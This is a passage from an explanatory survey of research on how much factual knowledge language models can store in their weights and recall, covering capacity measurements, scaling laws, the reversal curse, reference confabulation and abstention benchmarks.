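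Several other changes made little difference. LLaMA and Mistral architectures also reached about 2 bits per parameter at 1,000 exposures. So did a GPT-2 model without any feed-forward layers, which supports the earlier evidence that attention layers can store facts. At 100 exposures, however, removing the feed-forward layers reduced capacity by more than a third. Rounding finished models from 16-bit to 8-bit weights did not measurably reduce capacity, but 4-bit weights held only 0.7 bits each. Mixture-of-experts models, which run only some of their parameters for each token, kept most of their capacity. One design with 32 experts used 8.8% of its parameters at a time, yet an ordinary model of the same total size stored only 1.3 times as much.

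Bits per parameter measures how much a model has encoded, which can be more than it can recall. Models trained on a single, unchanging biography of each person still stored close to 2 bits per parameter, but they fail most questions. Two bits per parameter is therefore an upper limit on what a model can answer, and a model trained on text with too little variation can fall far below it.

### Random sequences and a higher figure

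In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) used random tokens instead of names, attributes and English text. Each training sequence had 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. A token therefore carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits and a sequence carries 704, with no pattern to help a model predict it. They trained GPT-2-style models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters for a million steps and measured how many bits each model saved when used to compress its own training data.

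As the datasets grew, the saving rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters, for instance, held 25.1 million bits, the content of about 36,000 sequences.

The gap between 3.6 and 2 bits probably reflects the task as well as the models. The opening tokens of a random sequence serve as the cue for the rest, and the model never has to restate the sequence in another form. Biographies also require the model to learn English sentences, which uses parameters but isn't included in Allen-Zhu and Li's count. The 2-bit figure is therefore more relevant for relational facts.

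Morris and colleagues also trained models with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, which doubles the bits in the weights and therefore the counting bound. Average capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so training evidently can't make much use of the extra precision.

Even at the higher figure, a model's capacity is small compared with the text it trains on. Morris and colleagues give the example of an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could memorise 3.6 gigabytes, about 1/2,000 of that amount. Ordinary text is compressible, so the comparison exaggerates the shortage, but the model would still have to leave out most details. In their experiments with real text, models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity, then increasingly learned general patterns instead.

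### Could a model hold all of Wikidata?

In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) used real facts, mainly from a table of 10 million companies with 22 fields, including founding date, legal representative and registered capital. They trained Qwen-style models with 20 million to 500 million parameters to complete a template for each fact, and tested them with the same template, so the results again concern encoding. They defined a model's capacity as the largest number of facts it could be trained on and still reproduce at least 95% of them exactly.

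With the number of passes fixed, capacity grew in proportion to the number of non-embedding parameters. These are all the parameters outside the embedding table, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. A line fitted to models with up to 38 million such parameters also predicted the capacity of one with 308 million. More passes (epochs) helped at first and then stopped helping, following the curve

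C = C* − α e^(−βE),

where E is the number of epochs, C* is the capacity after unlimited training, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. Capacity levelled off at around 1,000 epochs. Below about 35, the model could hardly memorise any set of facts to the 95% standard.

The relationship was also linear for triples from Wikidata. Lu and colleagues extrapolated it to the whole database, which they put at 15 billion triples, and concluded that a model would need 100 epochs and about 1,000 billion non-embedding parameters, or 67 per triple. The counting approach gives a smaller rough estimate. If every object were an equally likely choice among 100 million entities, a triple would carry 27 bits and the database about 400 billion. Storing that would take 200 billion parameters at 2 bits per parameter, or 400 billion at 1 bit per parameter, the rate for 100 exposures. Long strings and identification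 numbers can carry more than 27 bits, and predictable objects carry less, so both estimates are accurate to within a factor of several at best.

Basareh and colleagues object that the training was too short. Lu and colleagues measured scaling at between 50 and 200 epochs, although their own curve was still rising at that point, and they had only partly tuned the training settings for each model size. This is a fair objection to 1,000 billion as an estimate of the smallest possible model, but it weakens their practical conclusion less. General training often makes only one pass through its text, and most Wikidata triples concern obscure entities that won't appear in it 100 times, let alone 1,000.

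Lu and colleagues also tested whether redundant facts take up less capacity. When one attribute nearly determined another, such as a company's type and its type code, learning both together improved accuracy on each. But learning a fact in both directions, such as naming a company's representative and naming the company from the representative, took about as much capacity as learning two unrelated sets of facts. The same was true of facts that follow from two others, such as the difference in longitude between two companies. The models appeared to store both kinds of fact separately, though a database can derive them from records it already has.

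### Logarithmic width and the embedding table

In October 2026, Basareh and colleagues reported that vector length grows logarithmically, which looks like a much more favourable law. They built each dataset from n entities and three relations, giving N = 3n facts. Each fact is a triple whose object is drawn at random from all the entities. Each entity and each relation is a single token, and a model memorises the dataset only if its top-ranked answer is right for every fact. They studied the width d, the length of each token's vector, in models with one transformer layer.

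For each of 11 dataset sizes, from 45 to 49,920 facts, they searched for the smallest model width that worked. An automatic search tried 60 combinations of training settings for each of two learning-rate schedules, with three random starts per combination. Every training step used the whole dataset, and a run could last 40,000 steps after a warm-up, so each fact could be seen up to 40 times as often as in Allen-Zhu and Li's longest runs. Models close to the minimum width needed these long runs because they learned much more slowly.

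The smallest widths closely followed

d = 2.756 ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09.

A statistical test compared each candidate curve's misfit with the variation between random starts. It rejected a straight line, a power law and a plain logarithm, but not this formula. The evidence against a power law depends on the largest datasets, since up to 6,240 facts the test rejected neither the power law nor this formula.

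For N = 49,920, the formula gives a width of 19.7, and the measured average was 19.0. At a width of d = 19, a layer of this type has 12d² + 15d = 4,617 parameters. The dataset has 16,640 entities and three relations, so the embedding table has 16,643 rows of 19 numbers, or 316,217 parameters, which is 99% of the model. Counting only the layer gives about one parameter for every 11 facts, which makes storage look far more efficient than Lu and colleagues' 67 parameters per triple because it leaves out the embedding table.

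The counting bound shows that most of the information must be in the embedding table, where each entity's vector can encode the objects of its three facts. Choosing one of 16,640 objects takes 14.02 bits, so the 49,920 facts contain about 700,000 bits. The 4,617 parameters outside the table can hold fewer than 148,000 bits, even at 32 bits each. Divided by all 320,834 parameters, 700,000 bits come to 2.2 bits per parameter, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's figure.

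| Facts | Smallest width | Share of parameters in the embedding table | Bits per non-embedding parameter | Bits per parameter overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 3.3 | 25% | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| 780 | 9.0 | 68% | 5.7 | 1.80 |
| 6,240 | 14.3 | 92% | 25.7 | 2.11 |
| 49,920 | 19.0 | 99% | 151.6 | 2.18 |

In fact, a constant number of bits per parameter would itself produce logarithmic width in this design. The n entities have three facts each, with 3n log₂ n bits in total. When the embedding table dominates, the model has about nd parameters. If each holds c bits, then

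c · n · d ≈ 3n log₂ n, so d ≈ (3/c) log₂ n.

With c = 2.2 and n = 16,640, this gives 19.1. The number of vectors in the table grows in proportion to the number of entities. Each vector has to lengthen only slightly, because identifying one object among twice as many takes one more bit.

Logarithmic width shows that a model can look up facts with very few parameters. A single layer with fewer than 5,000 parameters can combine a subject with a relation and pick the right object out of thousands. Entities also don't need long vectors to stay distinguishable, which fits the mathematical result that the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d. But the model as a whole still grew in proportion to the information in its data, so logarithmic width doesn't show that storing facts takes exponentially fewer parameters.

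Another experiment by Basareh and colleagues supports this reading. They kept the number of facts at 9,216 but varied the numbers of entities and relations, from 9,216 entities with one relation to 96 entities with 96 relations, which shrank the vocabulary 48-fold. The minimum width rose from 6 to about 46, then fell to 45 for the last combination. With so few rows in the table, the layer had to hold most of the facts. Counting all parameters, the first model stores about 2.2 bits per parameter and the last about 1.8, so moving facts from the table to the layer only modestly reduced the bits stored per parameter.

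Large language models resemble the last case more than the first. They have fixed vocabularies and spell most names with several tokens, so a new person or film doesn't add a row of parameters. Basareh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether width stays logarithmic when the table can't grow. Wikidata is 300,000 times larger than their largest dataset.

Their work gives stronger evidence that training affects the result. When they tuned only the learning rate and the number of examples per step, as earlier studies had, the number of non-embedding parameters had to grow faster than the number of facts N, roughly as N^1.5. Models also needed as much width for redundant facts as for random ones. With full tuning, they needed less width for symmetric relations (if A is a sibling of B, then B is a sibling of A) and for relations that follow from two others. Lu and colleagues'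 finding that models save no capacity on derivable facts may therefore partly reflect how the models were trained. However, their reversed facts, which lead from an attribute back to a company, are harder to exploit than a symmetric relation.

A model can store more than 2 bits per parameter. Basareh and colleagues repeated the width search with OLMo-3, a more recent architecture, on datasets of up to 6,240 facts. OLMo-3 memorised the largest dataset with a width of 6, where GPT-2 had needed 14. That is more than 2.5 bits per parameter, even if OLMo-3 keeps separate tables for input and output tokens. Adding layers helped less. At a width of 8, going from one layer to 16 raised capacity less than sevenfold, from about 730 facts to 4,850, though the deeper models may have needed more training than they got.

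### How √N parameters can hold N facts

Some theorems seem to contradict the counting bound. *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (Kajitsuka and Sato, 2024) proves that a transformer can memorise the correct labels for N input sequences with about √N parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors, and that it can't do so with substantially fewer. A triple fits this description if the subject and relation are the sequence and the object is the label. For the 15 billion triples of Wikidata, √N is about 122,000. Lu and colleagues' estimate is about eight million times larger.

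Kajitsuka and Sato's construction can use only about √N parameters because each one has about √N bits of precision. Together they hold about N bits, as the counting bound requires. For Wikidata, each weight would have to encode information about a great many facts. It would need more than 100,000 bits, while actual weights have 16 or 32.

The network in the proof is also unusually narrow and deep. It is 14 units wide, and its depth grows as √N, so it would have on the order of 100,000 layers for Wikidata. The proof also assumes that distinct token vectors are at least a minimum distance apart. Without an assumption like this, the number of parameters has to grow in proportion to N.

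These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not whether training could find them. Morris and colleagues found that doubling the training precision from 16 to 32 bits raised capacity by only 9%, which is discouraging. When the number of bits per weight is fixed, the counting bound on the number of weights grows linearly with the information stored, and the √N result does not change that.

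Basareh and colleagues note that their non-embedding parameter count grows as (ln N)², more slowly than in the √N theorem. This comparison leaves out the embedding table, which makes it less impressive than it sounds. Kajitsuka and Sato's main theorem takes the token vectors as given, and they remark that including an embedding layer makes the parameter count depend on vocabulary size.

### Estimating the size of closed models

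If capacity grows with size, what a model knows should give some indication of its size. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the parameter counts of their leading models. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tries to estimate them from the models' answers to factual questions, using only the public interface. Li reasons that better training can make a small model reason as well as an older large one, but can't let it deduce the year an obscure museum opened.

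The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty. Many ask for founding years and similar facts from Wikidata. Another 345 ask for a computer scientist's research field and a paper, system, institution or co-author connected with that person. Six reference models of increasing size, from Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters to Gemini 3.1 Pro, define the tiers. For example, a question belongs to the third tier if the third model answers it and the second doesn't. The top tier contains the questions that no reference model can answer. Li removed 89 ambiguous or faulty questions, then averaged each model's accuracy scores from the seven tiers.

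Li then fitted a line to 93 models with published sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

accuracy = α log₁₀(parameters) + β.

The fit explains 91% of the variation in accuracy. Accuracy rises by about 15.9 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size. Li estimates a closed model's size by finding the size at which the fitted line matches the model's score.

| Model | Accuracy | Estimated parameters | 90% interval |
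|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 4.7 trillion | 1.5–15.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.5% | 3.5 trillion | 1.1–11.2 trillion |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5% | 3.0 trillion | 0.9–9.6 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 0.24 trillion | 0.07–0.75 trillion |

The intervals are wide because a change of one percentage point in score shifts the size estimate by about 16%. When Li left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the others, 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two. Some were far off, such as 490 billion parameters for a version of Nemotron that has 70 billion. The three largest estimates in the table are also extrapolations, since the largest open model has 1.6 trillion parameters and hardly any others reach 1 trillion.

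Refusals are a more serious problem, because a model that refuses to answer gets the same score as one that lacks the fact. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of fifth-tier questions, compared with 15% for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its score was 21.5 points lower. Taken literally, that gap would make Sonnet 4 more than 20 times smaller. Refusals probably also explain the low figure for Claude Opus 4.8. Li therefore treats the estimates for cautious models as lower bounds.

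How to score wrong answers is also a choice. An earlier version of the test deducted points for them. Two outside readers, Sturb and LawrenceC, found that its scoring differed from the written description and that the estimates for leading models were sensitive to the size of the deduction. Li's revised version drops the deduction. The fit to open models is about equally good with or without it, but individual estimates change by a factor of two or three, so a good fit doesn't show which scoring rule gives the right sizes.

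The capacity argument also supports less than Li implies. At about 9 bits for a founding year, 1,400 facts amount to about 13,000 bits, which would fit in 7,000 parameters. Counting bits therefore puts almost no useful lower limit on the size of a model that passes the whole test. The size estimates depend instead on the fitted line, and they assume that closed models learned from similar data to the open ones, with similar numbers of exposures. If a company trained longer on encyclopaedic text, its model would appear larger than it is.

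The test is more informative about groups of models than about single ones. Among mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters explained 67% of the variation in accuracy, while the number active for each token explained 41%, in line with Allen-Zhu and Li's result for small models. Li also compared 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At a given size, accuracy rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33, which is compatible with no improvement or with as much as 4 points a year. Over the same period, models of a given size gained about 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions that depends heavily on reasoning.

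## Which facts trained models can recall

Researchers who test models closed-book have long agreed that obscure facts fare worst, but their explanation for this has changed since 2022.

### The long-tail problem

In 2022, Mallen, Asai and colleagues published PopQA, a set of questions made from Wikidata triples about entities of widely differing popularity. According to Smith and colleagues' summary of the result, models could reliably recall facts only about popular entities and needed retrieved documents for less popular ones. Kandpal and colleagues similarly found that models answered questions about an entity more accurately when more training documents contained it.

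A year later, Sun, Xu and colleagues tested a range of models on a benchmark called Head-to-Tail to examine whether language models would replace knowledge graphs. Accuracy was again lower for obscure entities (the tail) than for well-known ones (the head), so the models could not replace knowledge graphs at the time, at least for the tail.

A model can get a closed-book question wrong because it never stored the fact or because it stored the fact but failed to retrieve it. PopQA and Head-to-Tail counted both as the same error. Most researchers took poor recall of rare facts to be a capacity problem, in which the facts had never made it into the weights. If that were the case, a graph store could hold the facts the model had no room for.

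### Separating storage from recall

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) introduces WikiProfile, a benchmark for telling these causes apart. It has 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, with ten questions about each. One example is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club in Manchester. The subject of a fact is the entity that comes first in the article, here Oasis, and the object is the one that comes later.

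| Task | What the model receives | Number per fact |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | The article's text, cut off just before "the Boardwalk club" | 1 |
| Contextual question | The same text, ending in a question about the venue | 1 |
| Direct question | A question about where Oasis first played | 2 |
| Reverse question | A question about which band first played at the Boardwalk | 2 |
| Multiple choice | Each direct and reverse question with four options | 4 |

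Each model answered every question eight times, and a second model graded the answers. If c answers were correct and i were incorrect, the grade for the question was

g = c / (c + i).

This leaves out partly correct answers and refusals, which made up less than 5% of the total. A model passes a question if g is above 0.5. It *encodes* a fact if it passes at least one of the first two tasks, where the source text serves as a cue. It *knows* a fact only if it passes all four direct and reverse questions.

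The two standards are deliberately different. One correct answer is enough to show that a fact is in the weights, but dependable recall shouldn't vary with the wording or direction of the question.

Models answered the direct and reverse questions both with and without thinking (generating text before the final answer). Some models had special training for this, and the others were instructed to reason step by step. Models always did the encoding tasks without thinking, because they might otherwise work out answers they hadn't stored.

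Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions and did most of the selection. It looked for objects that were hard to guess, wouldn't change over time and were the only right answer, and it used web searches to find questions with several possible answers. A fact was dropped if any of its questions failed. Of the 5,000 facts at this stage, 2,357 passed, and later checks removed about 200 more.

The same model also graded the answers, including those of other Gemini models. Calderon and colleagues compared its grades with those of a GPT-5-based grader, and the two agreed on 98.2% of 4,160 responses. Grading bias is therefore unlikely to explain the main results.

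### Stored but not recalled

The 13 models, all from Google and OpenAI, ranged from Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. The table gives results for six of them. Except in the last column, the results are percentages of all facts.

| Model | Encoded | Recalled directly | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but never recalled | Direct recall as a share of encoded facts |
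|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 64 | 24 | 7 | 33 | 37 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76 | 36 | 9 | 32 | 47 |
| GPT-5 mini | 83 | 44 | 20 | 19 | 53 |
| GPT-4.1 | 96 | 66 | 10 | 20 | 69 |
| GPT-5 | 95 | 62 | 22 | 12 | 65 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98 | 72 | 15 | 11 | 74 |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored nearly all the facts in the test. Without thinking, though, GPT-5 failed to recall 34% of all facts despite having encoded them, and Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26%. With thinking, they still failed to recall 12% and 11%, respectively. GPT-4.1, an older model without special training for thinking, directly recalled slightly more than GPT-5 did with thinking turned off.

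In *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, a summary for Google Research, Calderon and Yona (2026) concluded that future gains in accuracy may come more from better use of stored facts than from larger models or more data. They argued that scaling improves what a model stores more than what it can access. They cited the Gemma 3 family, where the share of facts not encoded fell from 85% in the smallest model to 23% in the largest, while recall failures became a larger part of the remaining errors.

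The errors shift this way partly because a model that encodes more facts has more of them to fail on. The last column of the table avoids this problem by counting only encoded facts. Larger Gemma models encoded more facts and also directly recalled a larger share of them: about 24% at 4 billion parameters, 37% at 12 billion and 47% at 27 billion.

### Popular and obscure pages

Calderon and colleagues also used WikiProfile to study the long-tail problem. Using page views as a measure of popularity, they compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth. GPT-5 encoded 98.4% of the popular facts and 90.7% of the obscure ones. Among the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 77.8% of the popular ones but only 52.9% of the obscure ones. GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern, with gaps of 7 percentage points in encoding and 20 in recall.

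Multiplying GPT-5's encoding and recall rates gives the share of facts it both encoded and directly recalled, which was about 77% for popular facts and 48% for obscure ones. If it had encoded obscure facts as often as popular ones but recalled them no better, this 29-point gap would have shrunk by only 4 points. If it had instead recalled them equally well but encoded no more of them, the gap would have shrunk by about 23 points.

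The 2022 finding therefore still holds for these models, but failure to store the facts explains little of it. That is plausible for facts from Wikipedia, since they would fit in a fairly small model by Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate and developers tend to include Wikipedia in their training data. But even the least-viewed fifth of these facts is about subjects that have their own article. Most entities in Wikidata are more obscure, and failure to store facts about them may still be the main problem.

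### The reversal curse

Some models can answer where Oasis played its first gig but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Berglund, Tong and colleagues called this the reversal curse. They found that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often fail when a question gives B and asks for A.

Models may fail to answer the reverse question because of how training stores facts. A sentence that names Oasis first and the venue later trains the model to predict the venue from the band. In the associative memory picture, this stores the venue under a key for the band, but not the band under a key for the venue. The reverse question then has no matching entry unless other text gives the two names in the opposite order. A graph store answers both questions from one triple.

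For Wikipedia facts, the effect is noticeable but far from total. The next table shows the percentage of encoded facts for which models, without thinking, passed both wordings of a question.

| Model | Direct, open answer | Reverse, open answer | Direct, multiple choice | Reverse, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.0 | 74.0 | 86.0 | 90.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.9 | 77.4 | 85.1 | 92.0 |
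| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.9 | 83.0 | 96.2 | 96.0 |

All models except Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones when they had to produce the answer themselves. In multiple choice the disadvantage disappeared, and nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions. Many of these facts probably also appear in the training data in the opposite order, which would explain why the gap for open answers is only 6 to 9 points.

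These figures cover only encoded facts. This could bias them in favour of the direct questions, because the encoding tasks test for the same object as those questions. Calderon and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the comparison with all facts, and separately for each type of answer, such as people or places.

They conclude that the reversal curse is a failure of recall, and that models store the association in both directions. They argue that if the link from the Boardwalk to Oasis were missing, models should do poorly on reverse questions in any format.

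Multiple choice is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the options include the name "Oasis". In the models that Geva and colleagues studied, early layers added many of a subject's attributes to the vector at its name. If the Boardwalk is among the attributes added for Oasis, a model could match that option to the question using only the link from band to venue. A right answer then shows that the fact is somewhere in the weights, which the encoding tasks had already established, but not that a reverse link exists. Lu and colleagues also found that reversed facts took up about as much capacity as unrelated ones, which suggests that models store the two directions separately.

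Direction also affects the headline results, which count a fact as known only if the model passes both direct and reverse questions. GPT-5 without thinking failed this standard for 38% of all facts. In 46% of those cases, it passed both direct questions and failed only in reverse. It failed only on direct questions in 24% and in both directions in 30%. Someone who asks only direct questions will therefore find GPT-5 more reliable than its overall score suggests.

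Calderon and colleagues found no measurable difference in recall between questions that closely followed the article's phrasing and more conversational versions. None of their 104 statistical tests across models and question types was significant after correction for the number of tests. In 2019, by contrast, a different template could change whether BERT gave the right answer. The finding also limits their broader claim that recall depends on how closely a question resembles the training text, since only their results on direction and popularity support it.

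### What thinking recovers

Thinking helped models specially trained for it recall 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but couldn't recall directly. GPT-5 recovered 64%. Step-by-step instructions helped the other models less, recovering about a third of such facts in GPT-4.1 and a fifth in the largest Gemma model.

Thinking helped most where recall without it was weakest. It raised GPT-5's recall of encoded facts by 26 points for obscure pages and 16 points for popular ones, cutting the gap between them from 25 points to about 15. It raised recall by 19 points for reverse questions and 12 points for direct ones, leaving a gap of only 2 points between them.

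Thinking may help the model retrieve a fact it already has, or it may help the model infer the answer from other facts. Calderon and colleagues favour retrieval, because thinking recovered at most about 20% of the facts that a model had not encoded. They acknowledge that inference could produce part of the difference between encoded and unencoded facts, since a model that lacks a fact probably also lacks the related facts needed to infer it. They also argue that each question concerns a single fact, so a model that has stored the answer does not need a chain of deductions.

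Retrieval and inference may be hard to separate for reverse questions. A model could list bands from Manchester and then recall where each first played, which turns one reverse lookup into several direct ones. Each step would be recall, but the whole procedure would be a search. This would help explain why thinking almost closes the reversal gap, even if the weights store only the link from band to venue.

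The strongest models could recall 10–20% of the facts only by thinking. Thinking takes extra computation, and nobody has a reliable way to tell in advance which questions need it. The totals for facts recalled either with or without thinking are slightly too high as a measure of what a model can recall, because thinking also made models lose some facts they had recalled directly.

### The limits of WikiProfile

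The selection rules favour recall from the weights, because every fact must come from Wikipedia, have a single right answer and not change. They exclude questions such as which languages a person speaks or who currently runs a company, although databases hold many such records. LAMA's results for BERT suggest that relations with several right answers are much harder for a model. A score of 95–98% therefore applies to facts that are unusually easy to learn, and shouldn't be assumed to hold for a large knowledge graph.

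The test for encoding is also lenient. For example, one fact is that three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. The completion task gives the model the opening of the article, including the year, the city, the style of music and the other three founders' names and instruments, and stops just before Paterson's name. The direct question mentions only the two bands and the word "bassist".

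A model may need all that context to retrieve the name, as models did in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with a single, unchanging biography per person. In WikiProfile, "encoded" can therefore mean little more than that the model can continue a familiar paragraph.

Some completions may also be good guesses. The selection process removed objects that Gemini 2.5 Pro judged easy to guess, but a long passage narrows down the possible answers. Running the same tasks on events after a model's training data ends would help check this, because any success there would have to come from guessing. Guessing probably isn't the main reason for the high scores, since encoding in the strongest models stayed close to its maximum even when Calderon and colleagues raised the pass mark from 0.5 to 0.99.

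The distinction between storage and recall matters mostly for predicting how models could improve. Errors caused by missing facts would take more capacity or more exposures to fix. But if most of the facts are already stored, better training or more thinking could close much of the gap to a graph store at the same model size, at least for subjects that Wikipedia covers. The distinction matters less to users, who get a wrong answer in both cases, and a closed-book model that fails on a third of its stored facts is a poor replacement for a lookup.

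### Recalling scholarly references

*Predictable Confabulations*, Smith and colleagues' study of the references models give, covers more obscure topics. Its 24 topics range from climate change, which has about 1.2 million scholarly works in the OpenAlex database, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. They asked 38 models for ten references on each topic and got 8,913 references to check.

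A checking service called SourceVerify scored each reference's title, authors, year, journal and identifier separately, and subtracted points for details that contradicted publication records. Smith and colleagues multiplied this score by another for relevance to the topic, which gave a quality between 0 and 1. For 16 models with published sizes, they fitted

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19).

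Here P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, which stands in for how often the topic appears in training data. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) produces the S-shaped curve. It stays near 0 for small models and rare topics, rises steeply in the middle and levels off towards 1. Putting the two extreme topics into the formula gives these predictions:

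| Model size | Climate change | School dropout in rural areas |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |

Model size alone explains 42% of the variation in quality, and topic frequency explains another 18%. According to the coefficients, making a model ten times larger compensates for a topic having about 1,600 times fewer publications, but the number of publications varies between topics by even more than that. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and the best overall score, scored 0.90 on climate change and only 0.43 on rural school dropout.

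Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on the rural topic, though their formula and published coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both figures are far above the 405 billion parameters of the largest model in the fit, so they indicate only that recalling facts about rare topics through scaling would take a much larger model. For the rarest topics, Smith and colleagues recommend retrieving documents instead.

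The errors changed as models grew. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters produced 215 references, and only 22 were verifiable. Eight of its nine references on political science were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Larger models more often named a real paper but got some details wrong. They also recalled lesser-known papers. The median paper that Llama 3.1 recalled correctly had 2,419 citations at 8 billion parameters and 806 at 405 billion.

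The interference account can reconcile these results, which point to size and frequency, with WikiProfile, which points to recall of facts that models already hold. A short question may not raise a rare fact's weak signal above the noise, while a full paragraph of context may, because it matches the stored key more closely. Neither study tested this directly, but it would explain why models can pass the encoding tasks for obscure facts and still fail ordinary questions about them.

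Recalling references is an imperfect test of recalling facts in general. A model can answer the prompt with any ten works on a topic, so it can choose the ones it remembers best, whereas a database query has one particular object as its answer. Broad topics also offer many more works to choose from, so the number of publications reflects both how often a topic appeared in the training data and how many right answers exist. Smith and colleagues accept that they can't separate the two. A reference is also harder to recall than a birthplace because it includes several exact details.

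The study is also correlational, uses only English topics and relies on one wording of the prompt. Lead author Matthew Smith co-founded SourceVerify and has a financial interest in it. His four co-authors checked the service against human reviewers without using his ratings. It agreed with the reviewers 94.4% of the time, and all its errors were failures to confirm real papers, which make models look slightly worse than they are.

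### Wrong answers and abstentions

None of these studies measures how well a model recognises what it can't recall. WikiProfile leaves refusals out of its grades, so a model that gives three correct answers, one wrong answer and four refusals to the same question gets 0.75 and passes. OpenAI's SimpleQA, a 2024 test of short questions with one right answer each, counts wrong answers and refusals separately.

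A newer closed-book test, AA-Omniscience, also penalises wrong answers. When the testing company Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health, business and software, and models answer them without tools. The company dropped questions that had become too easy, so new scores aren't comparable with old ones.

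The test has three main measures:

- accuracy = correct answers / all questions
- hallucination rate = wrong answers / all answers that are not correct, including refusals and partial answers
- net score = percentage correct − percentage wrong.

A hallucination rate of 50% means that when a model fails to give the right answer, it gives a wrong one half the time. It doesn't mean that half of all its answers are wrong.

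Two leading models differ widely in how often they answer wrongly. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. By the definitions above, it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and left only 10% unanswered or partly answered. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. These figures imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, and left more than a third unanswered or partly answered.

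Which model is the better store of facts depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. The net score subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one. Gemini 4 Carbon would still lead if the penalty were 0.6 points per wrong answer, but Claude Fable 5.1 would lead if it were below about 0.5. Newer models have since changed the accuracy ranking. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) placed GPT-6.2 Astra second to Claude Fable 5.2.

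Accuracy improved considerably within a year. Claude 4.1 Opus, the first overall leader, was 36% accurate on the original questions, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. A later leaderboard from Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 67%. Some of the gain could come from models having seen test questions, since 600 of the original 6,000 were public. On the current version, scores for the public and private questions are almost identical across 86 models, so leaks seem to have had little effect there.

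Models' willingness to abstain has changed even more, and not always in the same direction as their knowledge. Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash all had a hallucination rate of 88% in late 2025, The Decoder reported. A year later, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate on the new version of the test, 4%. Claude Opus 5's rate rose to 50% because it answered more often when uncertain, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. A model that knows very little can also have a low rate. MiniCPM5-1B, which has about 1 billion parameters, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis's earlier leaderboard, 1%. It can achieve this by declining almost every question it can't answer.

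Anthropic's Fable models pass certain requests to another model, so their scores aren't entirely their own. This happened on 9% of the questions when Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 in June. Artificial Analysis also selected the questions to be difficult, and they cover professional knowledge that doesn't always reduce to a triple. An accuracy of 68% therefore doesn't estimate how much of a knowledge graph a model could reproduce. The split between wrong answers and abstentions is more useful for comparing stores, because a graph query returns an empty result when no triple matches, whereas a model has to learn when to decline.

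## Adding and changing facts in the weights

Closed-book tests measure what a model learned from ordinary training text, but developers can also add chosen facts to an existing model. They can train the whole model on a knowledge graph, train a small set of extra weights for each entity, or alter a few existing weights to change one fact. In a graph store, they would add, replace or delete triples instead. Most of the difficulties with changing facts in a model arise because a new fact is stored in weights that many other facts already depend on.

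### Training on 46 million triples

In *Can Language Models Act as Knowledge Bases at Scale?*, He, Wang and Wang (2024) tried to load a large part of Wikidata into language models. They removed web links, images, coordinates and subjects without a Wikipedia page from a January 2022 snapshot. If a subject and relation had several objects, they kept one at random. This left 46 million triples, with 10.5 million entities and 2,157 relations. They trained two sizes of Google's T5 and two of Meta's LLaMA-2, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Each training item gave a subject and a relation in a fixed format, and the model had to produce the object. For the Palaeontological Museum in Munich and the relation "architect", the right output was "Leonhard Romeis".

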